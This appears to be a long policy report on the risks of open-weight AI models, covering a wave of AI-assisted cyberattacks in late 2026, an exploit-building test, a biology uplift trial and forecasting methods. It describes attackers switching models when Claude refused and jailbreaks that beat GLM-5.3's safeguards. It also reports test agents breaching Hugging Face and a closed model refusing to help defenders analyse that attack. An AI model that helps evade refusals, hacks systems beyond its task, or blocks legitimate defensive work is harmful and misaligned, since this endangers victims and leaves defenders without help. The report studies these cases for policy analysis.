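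Whether keeping control was best depended more on the harm done by opportunistic attackers than on how fast sophisticated ones found substitutes. Keeping control was best in 2.5% of combinations when that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. It was best in 25.3% of combinations when sophisticated attackers' speed was in the slowest quarter, and in 12.9% when it was in the fastest.

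Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other. A release like GLM-5.3 breaks this assumption because it becomes available to everyone at once, and Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such shared events. The model also requires three inputs that nobody has measured reliably: how long a criminal group or a hospital takes to get a model it can use in practice, how quickly defenders turn access into protection, and how much harm newly equipped attackers do. Better estimates of the lag wouldn't supply these inputs, because they measure only the time between two releases.

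## What happens when dangerous capabilities become widely available

Commey's model requires an estimate of how much harm newly equipped attackers do, and some real figures began to appear in October 2026. Security specialists named the month "Black October" because so many hacks and serious software flaws came to light. AI was involved in several of them, sometimes used by attackers and sometimes by researchers looking for flaws to fix. There is much less evidence for biology, and the most direct comes from a single randomised trial.

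### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 20 October, its maintainers announced an emergency update for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server, and they released the fixes the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the US National Security Agency urged website owners to install them at once or go offline until they could. Many sites, including government ones, went offline as a precaution.

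Researchers had used closed models to find the flaws. Sundararajan, who works on software verification at IIT Delhi, writes that the company Calif used OpenAI's models and that Wiz, which Google owns, used in-house ones. The possibility of such an attack had come up as early as 2004, but researchers couldn't make one work until they had AI to help.

Defenders had only a short head start. Dan Lorenc, whose company heard in advance that a PHP problem was coming, wrote that his team found the flaw that night with a frontier model. The details then leaked more than six hours before the planned release. Amazon reported attacks as early as 17 October, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *The Hackening* (2026). The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. These figures don't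 show how many attacks succeeded or which models, if any, the attackers used.

Mother Jones concluded that open-weight models "aren't the only cause for cybersecurity concern", which is clearly true of how people found these flaws. It added that these models could be quite helpful in exploiting the flaws.

### Attacks on Latin American banks

On 21 October, the security company Straiker reported that the criminal group CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. The group combined Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, which are closed, with Kimi, whose weights Moonshot publishes. When Claude or another model refused a request, its system switched to Kimi, and if Kimi also refused, it used attack code the group had written in advance, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* (2026).

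Refusals may therefore have slowed the attackers without stopping them. Anthropic also revoked the compromised credential that gave the group access to Claude. Moonshot couldn't have cut off access to a private copy of Kimi, but it isn't clear that the group had one. If the group used a hosted service instead, the operator could have cut off its access.

Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* warns that the figure of 400 refers to targets, and Straiker didn't say how many breaches succeeded or how much money was stolen. It did find a database of 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) notes that Straiker didn't name the banks and that the extent of the damage needs independent confirmation. The news site The Information has seen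 records of sensitive data stolen from one institution, so the operation probably did some harm, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Anthropic's tests had suggested a sharper difference between closed and open models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. CyberCartel apparently got useful work out of Claude anyway. The results are compatible, because the group may have used other techniques and Claude did refuse some of its requests. But a test of simple techniques can't show that a persistent criminal will get nothing useful from a closed model.

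### ARTEX

More of the confirmed harm involves ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. A Chinese engineer published it on 26 July for legitimate security testing, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. He withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. ARTEX does not include a model, so attackers can use it with closed or open ones.

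The table combines Kiến Thức's report, iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and the FBI alert described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

| Targets | Suspected attacker | Reported scale | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Probably one person based in China | Personal information on about 67,000 people stolen | Claude (closed) |
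| Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | Access to more than 2,250 customer accounts | Not reported |
| Foreign ministries, telecoms, and American chip and defence organisations | Vapor Panda, a group linked to China | More than 200 targeted, with intruders confirmed inside nine | Mainly DeepSeek (open-weight), and an unidentified commercial model |
| Financial institutions, mostly in South-East Asia | Storm-3358, a criminal group thought to operate from Cambodia | Not published | Not reported |

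The Vanguard USA gives a much higher figure for Vapor Panda: about 140 breached targets in 11 days. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the attacks, confirmed that intruders went on to work inside nine organisations, so nine is the safer number.

The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that they mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed this to the models' capabilities, low price and lack of visible guardrails when users presented an attack as security testing. This is the strongest evidence that open-weight models contributed to the autumn's attacks. It is weaker evidence that the attacks depended on the weights being published, because attackers could have bought access to the models from DeepSeek without downloading anything. Open weights do make it harder to cut attackers off, since other companies can host the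 same models if DeepSeek bans an attacker.

The FBI's finding also complicates the idea of a single capability threshold. Attackers most often chose a cheap model over GLM-5.3, which CAISI had judged the best open-weight model at hacking. For breaking into many poorly defended organisations, a model's low price and few refusals may matter more than its ability to build a new exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). A policy that restricted only Mythos-level models would not have prevented the DeepSeek attacks.

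Some attackers use stolen credentials instead of paying for AI models. Amazon recorded a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole credentials for AI services, and the attackers used those credentials to pay for the search for more credentials. Account bans help against this only if somebody notices the theft.

ARTEX, an AI framework, saves attackers a great deal of time. Microsoft found that Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In another case, an agent took data within five minutes of starting its search. But Microsoft told Help Net Security (*Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026) that ARTEX brings no new techniques and makes so many rapid requests that it stands out in computer logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the same is true of agentic attack tools generally, though it warns that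 future ones may be harder to detect.

Rohit Nambiar, a security researcher at Google, called one campaign "a warning shot" by unskilled hackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge. *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers as saying that AI "hasn't come up with new attack paths". Organisations with good basic security therefore still have some protection. But many hospitals, schools and small companies lack the staff to read their logs, so even an attack that leaves obvious traces can succeed against them.

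### Binance and the French supermarkets

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of the month. The next day, analysts told The National that there was no sign of AI in the attack (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026), so the theft is poor evidence about open-weight models.

Binance's own report, published on 3 November, slightly changed that account. The hackers compromised an employee's computer through a fake job interview, then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). So AI did play a part, but it was Binance's own system, and the hackers got to it by deceiving people over several months. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted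 about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The FBI blames North Korea, whose leader's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

The reported cost of AI-assisted hacking in October depends almost entirely on whether Binance is counted. Including it brings the total to billions of dollars, but investigators of the other attacks mostly reported stolen records and compromised accounts rather than financial losses.

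After an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets, people speculated that the attackers had used AI, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty built working exploits for the same refrigeration systems with AI's help in 28 minutes, for about $6. This makes an AI-assisted attack plausible, but the systems may also have been easy to break into without AI.

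### Whether attacks became more common

Individual cases can't show whether hacking increased overall. Reuters asked 16 companies that respond to breaches, sell security technology or insure against attacks. Most reported sharp rises in October 2026, many of them between 30% and 100%, compared with October 2025 or with the rest of 2026. Sygnia's cases tripled from a year earlier, and Kroll's rose by 72%. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June (The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026).

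Not every company saw this. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in October 2025. Rapid7's count rose by 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level, so a smaller share of its incidents were severe than a year earlier. That would fit attackers using cheap agents to carry out many more ordinary intrusions.

The survey is still fairly good evidence that attacks became more common, since it covers companies in several countries and the largest increases are hard to explain as noise. However, some requests for help may have come from companies frightened by the PHP news, and the 16 firms aren't a random sample. The survey is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the firms didn't separate attacks with open models from attacks with closed ones, so nobody can use their figures to calculate how much harm open release added.

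### Epoch AI's patch-gap test

A controlled test can show what one open-weight model can do, but not how many people are harmed in practice. Epoch AI ran such a test on the "patch gap", the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. In open-source software, attackers can read a fix as soon as it enters the public code and learn which flaw it repairs. Working out how to exploit that flaw used to take considerable time and expertise.

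*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used public security fixes to build working exploits for all six versions of the Firefox browser that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The exploits let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was available when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's.

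The $1,000 price doesn't include the preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including building a realistic offline environment and running early trials. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed to break into it. A criminal group could perhaps do the preparation more cheaply, or reuse someone else's, but an amateur with $1,000 couldn't simply have repeated the experiment.

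Six successes in six attempts also leave some doubt about how reliable the attack would be in future. If the attempts were independent, an attack that works 61% of the time would still succeed in all six about 5% of the time. The attempts weren't fully independent, because those on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI told Mozilla about that flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in the version released on 27 October. Later attacks of this kind should be harder, though Epoch AI expects open-weight models to keep improving at them.

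The researchers attacked their own test system. They don't know whether criminals have done the same, how many people such an attack would reach or how quickly defenders would notice it. They also don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

Their result does explain why the speed of updates matters so much. Suppose that a browser sends out updates every R days, that fixes become public at random times in between, and that an attacker needs E days to turn one into an attack. If everyone installs the next update immediately, the average time for which users are exposed is

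(R − E)² / (2R), when E is less than R

Firefox and Chrome release updates every week. An attacker who needs two weeks is always too late, but one who needs two days has an average of 1.8 days in which to attack. Updating twice a week would cut this to 0.3 days. So AI can give attackers an advantage that defenders can largely remove by releasing updates more often, without anyone restricting the model. Real users would be exposed for longer than this, because many put off updates and some fixes take more than one release cycle.

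### The Hugging Face breach

Supporters of open weights point to an attack that used closed models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion exploited at least three previously unknown security flaws across the two companies' systems. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

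A few days after the disclosure, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, published *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026). He wrote that closed models had failed to help the victim, Hugging Face, because of their guardrails, and that an open model had "helped save the day". Hugging Face's staff had turned to the open model, GLM-5.2, after a closed model refused to analyse the attack. They ran it on their own machines, so no credentials or sensitive records left the company.

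Ng has the basic facts right. Epoch AI agrees on whose models carried out the attack, and the Manhattan Institute, quoted earlier, gives the same account of the refusal and of GLM-5.2. But "save the day" overstates GLM-5.2's role, because the agents had already obtained some datasets and credentials before it helped people understand and respond to the attack.

Ng's broader claim that openness ultimately makes technology safer needs more evidence than this case. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was far worse at hacking than the best closed models. A policy that kept only the weights of Mythos-level models private would have left GLM-5.2 available. The breach is therefore a good reason not to restrict capable open models in general, but a much weaker reason to publish the strongest ones.

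The Internet Archive used both kinds of tool during the PHP emergency. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, wrote that his staff used Claude to patch their older versions of PHP, and models on their own machines to run simulated attacks against the repaired site. They had the site running again within a day. An organisation with less skilled staff might not have managed this even with the same models.

### What the evidence says about attack and defence in computing

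Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders find flaws first, as earlier automated tools did. The PHP discovery partly supports this, since researchers working with the maintainers understood the flaws before most attackers did. In July, Epoch AI also thought the most capable models had mainly improved security so far, because companies were disclosing and repairing far more serious flaws. It attributed this to the limits OpenAI and Anthropic had placed on access. According to Mother Jones, the monthly count of critical flaws for large technology companies and open-source projects had risen from a couple of dozen in a typical month a few years ago to about 600.

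But each of those flaws needs a fix, and Epoch AI's later experiment shows that a published fix can guide an attacker. Volunteers did much of the work of fixing PHP, and the official fixes didn't cover older versions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI called the process too slow and manual for the number of discoveries he expects. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi told The National that AI has made finding weaknesses cheap, "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

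The balance between attackers and defenders seems to depend on how fast an organisation can install fixes. A browser maker that updates its users every week can recover quickly, while a hospital running old software may stay exposed for months. Judging by the rise in ordinary intrusions, attackers probably gained more than defenders in the autumn of 2026 at organisations that are slow to install fixes. There is little sign so far that attacks on well-defended targets have become more severe.

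That may be temporary. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. People who make such estimates expect AI to eventually work through the stock of old flaws and help people write software with fewer new ones. But Altman told an interviewer that he no longer thinks people can patch every bug, and that they will have to "completely switch the defense model". Delaying the strongest open models by a year or so could prevent a lot of harm if Clinton is right, but if Altman is right, a delay is useful only if people use the time to rebuild their systems.

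### The trial of novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models and the internet, or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

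Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models gave no visible help on this main outcome, but only nine people finished, and a difference of one person could easily be chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the models could have made success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. A trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

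People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help could matter if it applied to every step of a long project. If each of three independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed (1.4³ ≈ 2.7). The trial found no such gain in its main outcome, but it was too small to rule one out.

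The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than those of late 2026. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't show how much a current model would help a beginner, or how much any model would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. People who cite the trial to defend publishing the weights of today's best models are assuming that practical laboratory skill will remain the bottleneck. Those who dismiss it need evidence beyond higher scores on written biology tests that newer models have removed that bottleneck.

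Tests of safeguards also don't measure whether a model's answers would help anyone succeed in causing harm. CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. That result describes how often the model refuses to answer, and users can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway.

### Why defence may be slower in biology

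Amodei's fear about biology rests on how long it takes to respond. PHP's maintainers could send everyone the same fix a day after announcing the flaws. COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any others in history, but vaccination campaigns still didn't start until December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slowed it (2^20 ≈ 1,050,000).

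This argument is strong for epidemic response but weaker for prevention, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders that Narayanan and Kapoor want to improve, because screening doesn't have to be faster than an epidemic. But it has to catch nearly every dangerous order, and it works poorly if some suppliers don't take part. Clean indoor air and stocks of protective equipment would also help against a new virus, if governments paid for them in advance.

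People can also learn from attacks much faster in computing than in biology. Hackers attack all the time, so defenders find out within weeks which tools are dangerous and adjust. Biological attacks are so rare that years without one would be weak evidence about whether models had made them easier. Waiting for demonstrated harm, as the signatories of the open-weights letter suggest, is therefore much riskier in biology than in computing.

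Nobody has measured the offence-defence balance in biology. The trial measured one part of the attacker's task, for beginners using models that are now old. The comparison of response times is an argument about what would happen if an attack succeeded. Together, the trial and the comparison support a lower capability threshold for biology than for hacking, because a mistake would be much harder to reverse. They don't show that any existing open-weight model has reached that threshold.

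## Which forecasts could settle the disagreement

In "The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken", posted on Interconnects on 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote that people who fear open weights had "effectively been making a falsifiable prediction", namely that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure and do harm on a scale nobody had seen from AI. He thought the prediction was failing because, in his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had changed. He added that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

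The PHP emergency began two weeks later. On 30 October, Lambert reprinted the passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) and looked up what people had said in April. Anthropic had warned on 7 April that the fallout "could be severe" if abilities like those of Mythos spread. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the software on Earth, and that "It would be chaos." On 10 April, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

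Lambert thinks Wiblin and Anthropic exaggerated. He finds Mowshowitz more reasonable because there has been some chaos, though he says it has so far affected only people who run large digital products. He still largely stands by his earlier post but is "nervous about it". He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He thinks the word suits people who already expected a difficult period but understates the problem to everyone else.

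October's attacks are compatible with everything these four said. Lambert's idea of "fine" allowed for "a clear increase in cybersecurity incidents". Anthropic said only what "could" happen, which is compatible with any outcome, and nobody said how bad things must get to count as chaos or a disaster. None of the quoted statements includes a deadline or a probability.

The three warnings were also about Mythos itself spreading, and as far as anyone knows it hasn't. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. If the autumn brought less harm than the warnings suggested, they may have been wrong, or the delay may have worked.

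To score a forecast, people have to agree in advance on an event, a deadline and a source that will decide whether the event happened, and each forecaster has to give a probability. A common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a disaster a 60% chance would score 0.16 if it happened and 0.36 if it didn't. The phrase "could be severe" gives no probability, so it can't be scored.

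Even with numerical forecasts, the disaster-free weeks that Lambert cited would have been weak evidence. Suppose someone had given GLM-5.3 a 60% chance of causing a disaster in its first year, with the risk spread evenly over time. Their forecast would still have implied a 91% chance of no disaster in the 39 days between its release and Lambert's post (0.4^(39/365) ≈ 0.91).

### Why short-term forecasts rarely bring people together

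*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives some reason to hope that better forecasts would help. It uses software to map the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists about AI had made on Lex Fridman's podcast, covering human extinction, jobs and personal relationships. It concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and predictions, which evidence can in principle settle, and much less about morals.

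An earlier experiment shows how slowly this may happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked with 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

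The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Over the project, the median worried participant's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the project's arguments.

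The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

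This is partly because the two groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were poor cruxes for both groups, though people argue about them constantly.

The two groups also expected the danger at very different times. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Events by 2030 can provide little evidence about a forecast that distant.

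The experiment was small, and the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. Most of its questions don't resolve until 2030, so nobody yet knows which group forecasts better. A related project by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Conditional Trees, uses experts' forecasts to work out which chains of events would be most informative about AI risk. Disputes about open weights should be easier to settle than the one in the experiment, because many of them concern the next year or two.

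Researchers in other fields don't often convert their opponents either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and about 41% that it was complicated. Some in this last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which would be a useful result for open weights too. For example, open release might help defenders at companies with good security staff but help attackers everywhere else.

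### What would change the forecasters' minds

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* present different views of AI's future. In July 2025, some of their writers spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future that could be used to test those views. To their surprise, they found none, and they afterwards wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

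When both sides expect the same outcome, seeing it happen gives no reason to prefer one side's forecasts over the other's. Both thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Both also thought "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

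Both sides could turn out to be wrong, though. The essay also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, both sides may have been too cautious.

Their forecasts diverge for later years. In 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also accept that successful recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. The AI Futures Project also calls self-improvement the key point of disagreement.

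Narayanan has suggested an earlier test. According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, he said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period ends this month, but he could reasonably question whether any current assistant is general enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed their record in September 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. In May they had argued that AI would probably keep helping defenders find flaws. By September they thought it "plausible" that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack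 and defence, and said this possibility was reason enough for urgent action.

They also claimed a success for their "continuity hypothesis", which holds that dangerous behaviour by AI agents will become obvious while the agents are still far from being able to do serious harm. They think the Hugging Face breach supports it, because the agents hid their traces badly and the public reacted fiercely. They say their framework will also be tested by whether AI companies now change their behaviour. But they don't say what change would count or by when, so this test has the same problem as Lambert's "fine".

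### What bond prices reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might show what they expect even if nobody states a forecast. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Daniel Björkegren examined American bond yields around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025.

From 15 trading days before a model's release to 15 days after it, yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, although the rise around open releases alone was less certain. A model's test scores, its distance from the frontier and, for open models, whether a Chinese company had made it didn't explain the pattern.

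This doesn't show which side investors agree with. In theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or if they expect humanity to die out, so long-term interest rates should rise in both cases. Higher yields around open releases could therefore mean that investors expected more growth or more danger. They could also mean that companies planned to borrow to build their own systems, or that the release dates coincided with other news. The releases in the study also all came before Mythos Preview.

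### Seven questions that people could score

The questions in this table are this report's own. The fourth column contains inferences from people's published views, and none of these people has agreed to the tests.

| Event | Date | Source | What stated views imply | What would lose support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth:** the highest ECI score rises by at least 21 points during 2027 | 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI, with both scores from the same edition | AI Futures: yes, if AI automates AI research in 2027. Lambert: no | If yes, waiting for small attacks as a warning. If no, limits on pace that assume a runaway acceleration |
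| **Lag:** open-weight models released in 2027 trail closed ones in hacking by more than nine months on average | 31 March 2028 | AISI, or Epoch AI's hacking index if AISI publishes no figure | Kapoor and Narayanan: no. Amodei: yes, if America enforces limits on chips and distillation | If yes, the argument that withholding buys only a few months. If no, plans that need a long head start |
| **Severe harm:** an attack that relied on a downloaded model causes $1 billion in direct losses, or stops emergency care at 20 hospitals for a day | 31 December 2027 | A public finding by an American, British or EU government agency | Wiblin's "disaster": yes. Lambert's "fine": no | If yes, publishing Mythos-level models without delay. If no, limits that assume an imminent disaster |
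| **Ordinary attacks:** American victims report at least twice as many ransomware attacks and data breaches in 2027 as in 2025 | Spring 2028 | The FBI's annual report on internet crime | Mowshowitz's "chaos": yes. Lambert's "acceleration": no | If yes, relying on today's defences. If no, emergency limits on release |
| **Defenders catching up:** the best open-weight model turns public fixes into working attacks on at most one of six consecutive Firefox versions | 30 June 2028 | A repeat of Epoch AI's patch-gap test, with the same 48-hour limit | Jason Clinton of Anthropic: yes. Altman: probably no | If yes, further delays because of hacking. If no, short delays meant to last until old flaws are fixed |
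| **Defensive benefit:** schools, hospitals and small agencies fix serious flaws at least as fast with an open-weight model as with vetted access to the best closed one | 31 December 2028 | A randomised trial with at least 100 organisations | Andrew Ng: yes. Amodei: not necessarily | If yes, vetted access as a substitute for open weights. If no, publishing the strongest weights to help defenders |
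| **Biological uplift:** beginners with an open-weight model from 2026 or later complete a set of virus-related laboratory tasks at least twice as often as beginners with only the internet | 31 December 2028 | A randomised trial with at least 640 people | Amodei: yes, for a sufficiently capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor: no, if practical skill is the main barrier | If yes, publishing such models without testing them. If no, limits that assume models help beginners |

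The growth threshold is halfway between Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year and double that rate, 28. A lower threshold might produce a "yes" by chance, because each score is uncertain by several points. The biology trial needs 640 people because about 6.6% of the beginners without AI succeeded in the 2026 trial. With 320 people in each group, a new trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The loss and hospital figures in the third question are only a judgement about what most people would call a disaster.

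A year without the severe-harm event would shift opinion less than a year with it. Suppose people who share Wiblin's view give the event a 60% chance, people who share Lambert's give it 5%, and an undecided reader thinks the two views equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the reader should become 92% confident in Wiblin's view (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92). If it doesn't, the reader's confidence in Wiblin's view should fall only from 50% to 30% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.30).

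A year without a successful attack may also mean that the warning worked. If hospitals improve their security because they expect an attack, and the attack then fails, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. Forecasters can partly avoid this by giving two probabilities, one for what happens if developers publish the strongest weights and one for what happens if they don't. Only one of the two can ever be scored, but the difference between them matters most for policy.

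The growth question is probably the least likely to change anyone's view of open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about misuse on how well society can prepare, and Jeremy Howard would want wider access if progress were faster. The questions about harm and defence are closer to what people disagree about, but they are harder to answer.

### The problem of attributing attacks

To answer the third question, investigators must find out which model an attacker used and whether it ran beyond its developer's control. They often can't. When no agency makes a finding, the table shows a "no" even if an open model was responsible.

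*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests a way to report this kind of ignorance honestly. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which mathematicians call the Belief, and at most 4/6, which they call the Plausibility.

Investigators could report the share of attacks that involved open-weight models as a range. If they found open-weight models in 10 of 100 attacks, found only closed models in 20, and couldn't tell in the other 70, the share would be between 10% and 80%. Reporting only the 10% figure would be misleading.

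Evidence of misuse is also more likely to be missing for open-weight models, because companies can monitor how people use closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned their accounts. Anthropic would not have seen this if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Published counts of misuse will therefore tend to make closed models look worse, relative to open-weight ones, than they are.

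Governments could reduce this problem by requiring large organizations that are hacked to report what investigators learn about the models involved. Hosting companies could also keep records of serious abuse. Neither measure would reveal much about a careful criminal who runs models on private hardware.

### Rules that depend on test results

People who disagree about a forecast may still agree on what to do if it comes true. A conditional policy applies a rule only when a test gives a particular result. For example, the policy could let developers publish any model unless evaluators found that it more than doubled beginners' success at making a virus.

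Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's best open-weight model will be dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 5%. The second person has good reason to oppose a ban, which by their estimate would block a model that is 95% likely to be safe. But both can support a rule that blocks the model only if it fails a safety test, provided the test is accurate. The second person would expect only a 5% chance that the rule blocks the model, and the first would be protected if the model is dangerous.

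This may explain why people who agree on little else support testing. Amodei wants it to be mandatory. According to thezvi's notes, Altman told reporters he was open to that too, though the "right version matters a lot". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan rank pre-release evaluations low on their scale of extraordinary interventions. They also signed the joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, which says that independent auditors should regularly evaluate frontier models during and at the end of training.

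The disagreement is then about where to set the threshold, who runs the tests, and what happens when a model fails. Özcan and colleagues think specialists should have more say, and suggest that bodies such as NATO's cyber defence centre and the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons work with AI security institutes. The specialists would help make the tests realistic and learn early about new AI capabilities.

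The main weakness of a conditional policy is that test results may come too late. The biology trial of mid-2025 models came out in February 2026, roughly eight months after the models did. If open-weight models trail by four months, people could have downloaded equally capable ones before the results came out.

Governments could require developers to hold each model back until tests of that model finish. That would work for developers who have to obey, but a foreign competitor could publish a similar model before a laboratory trial ends. Evaluators could instead use results from older models and leave a safety margin. If capability grows by g points a year and a test takes d years, the rule should apply g × d points below the dangerous level. With growth of 14 ECI points a year and an eight-month test, the margin is about 9 points. But nobody knows which ECI score is dangerous, so regulators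 would have to calculate a separate margin for each skill.

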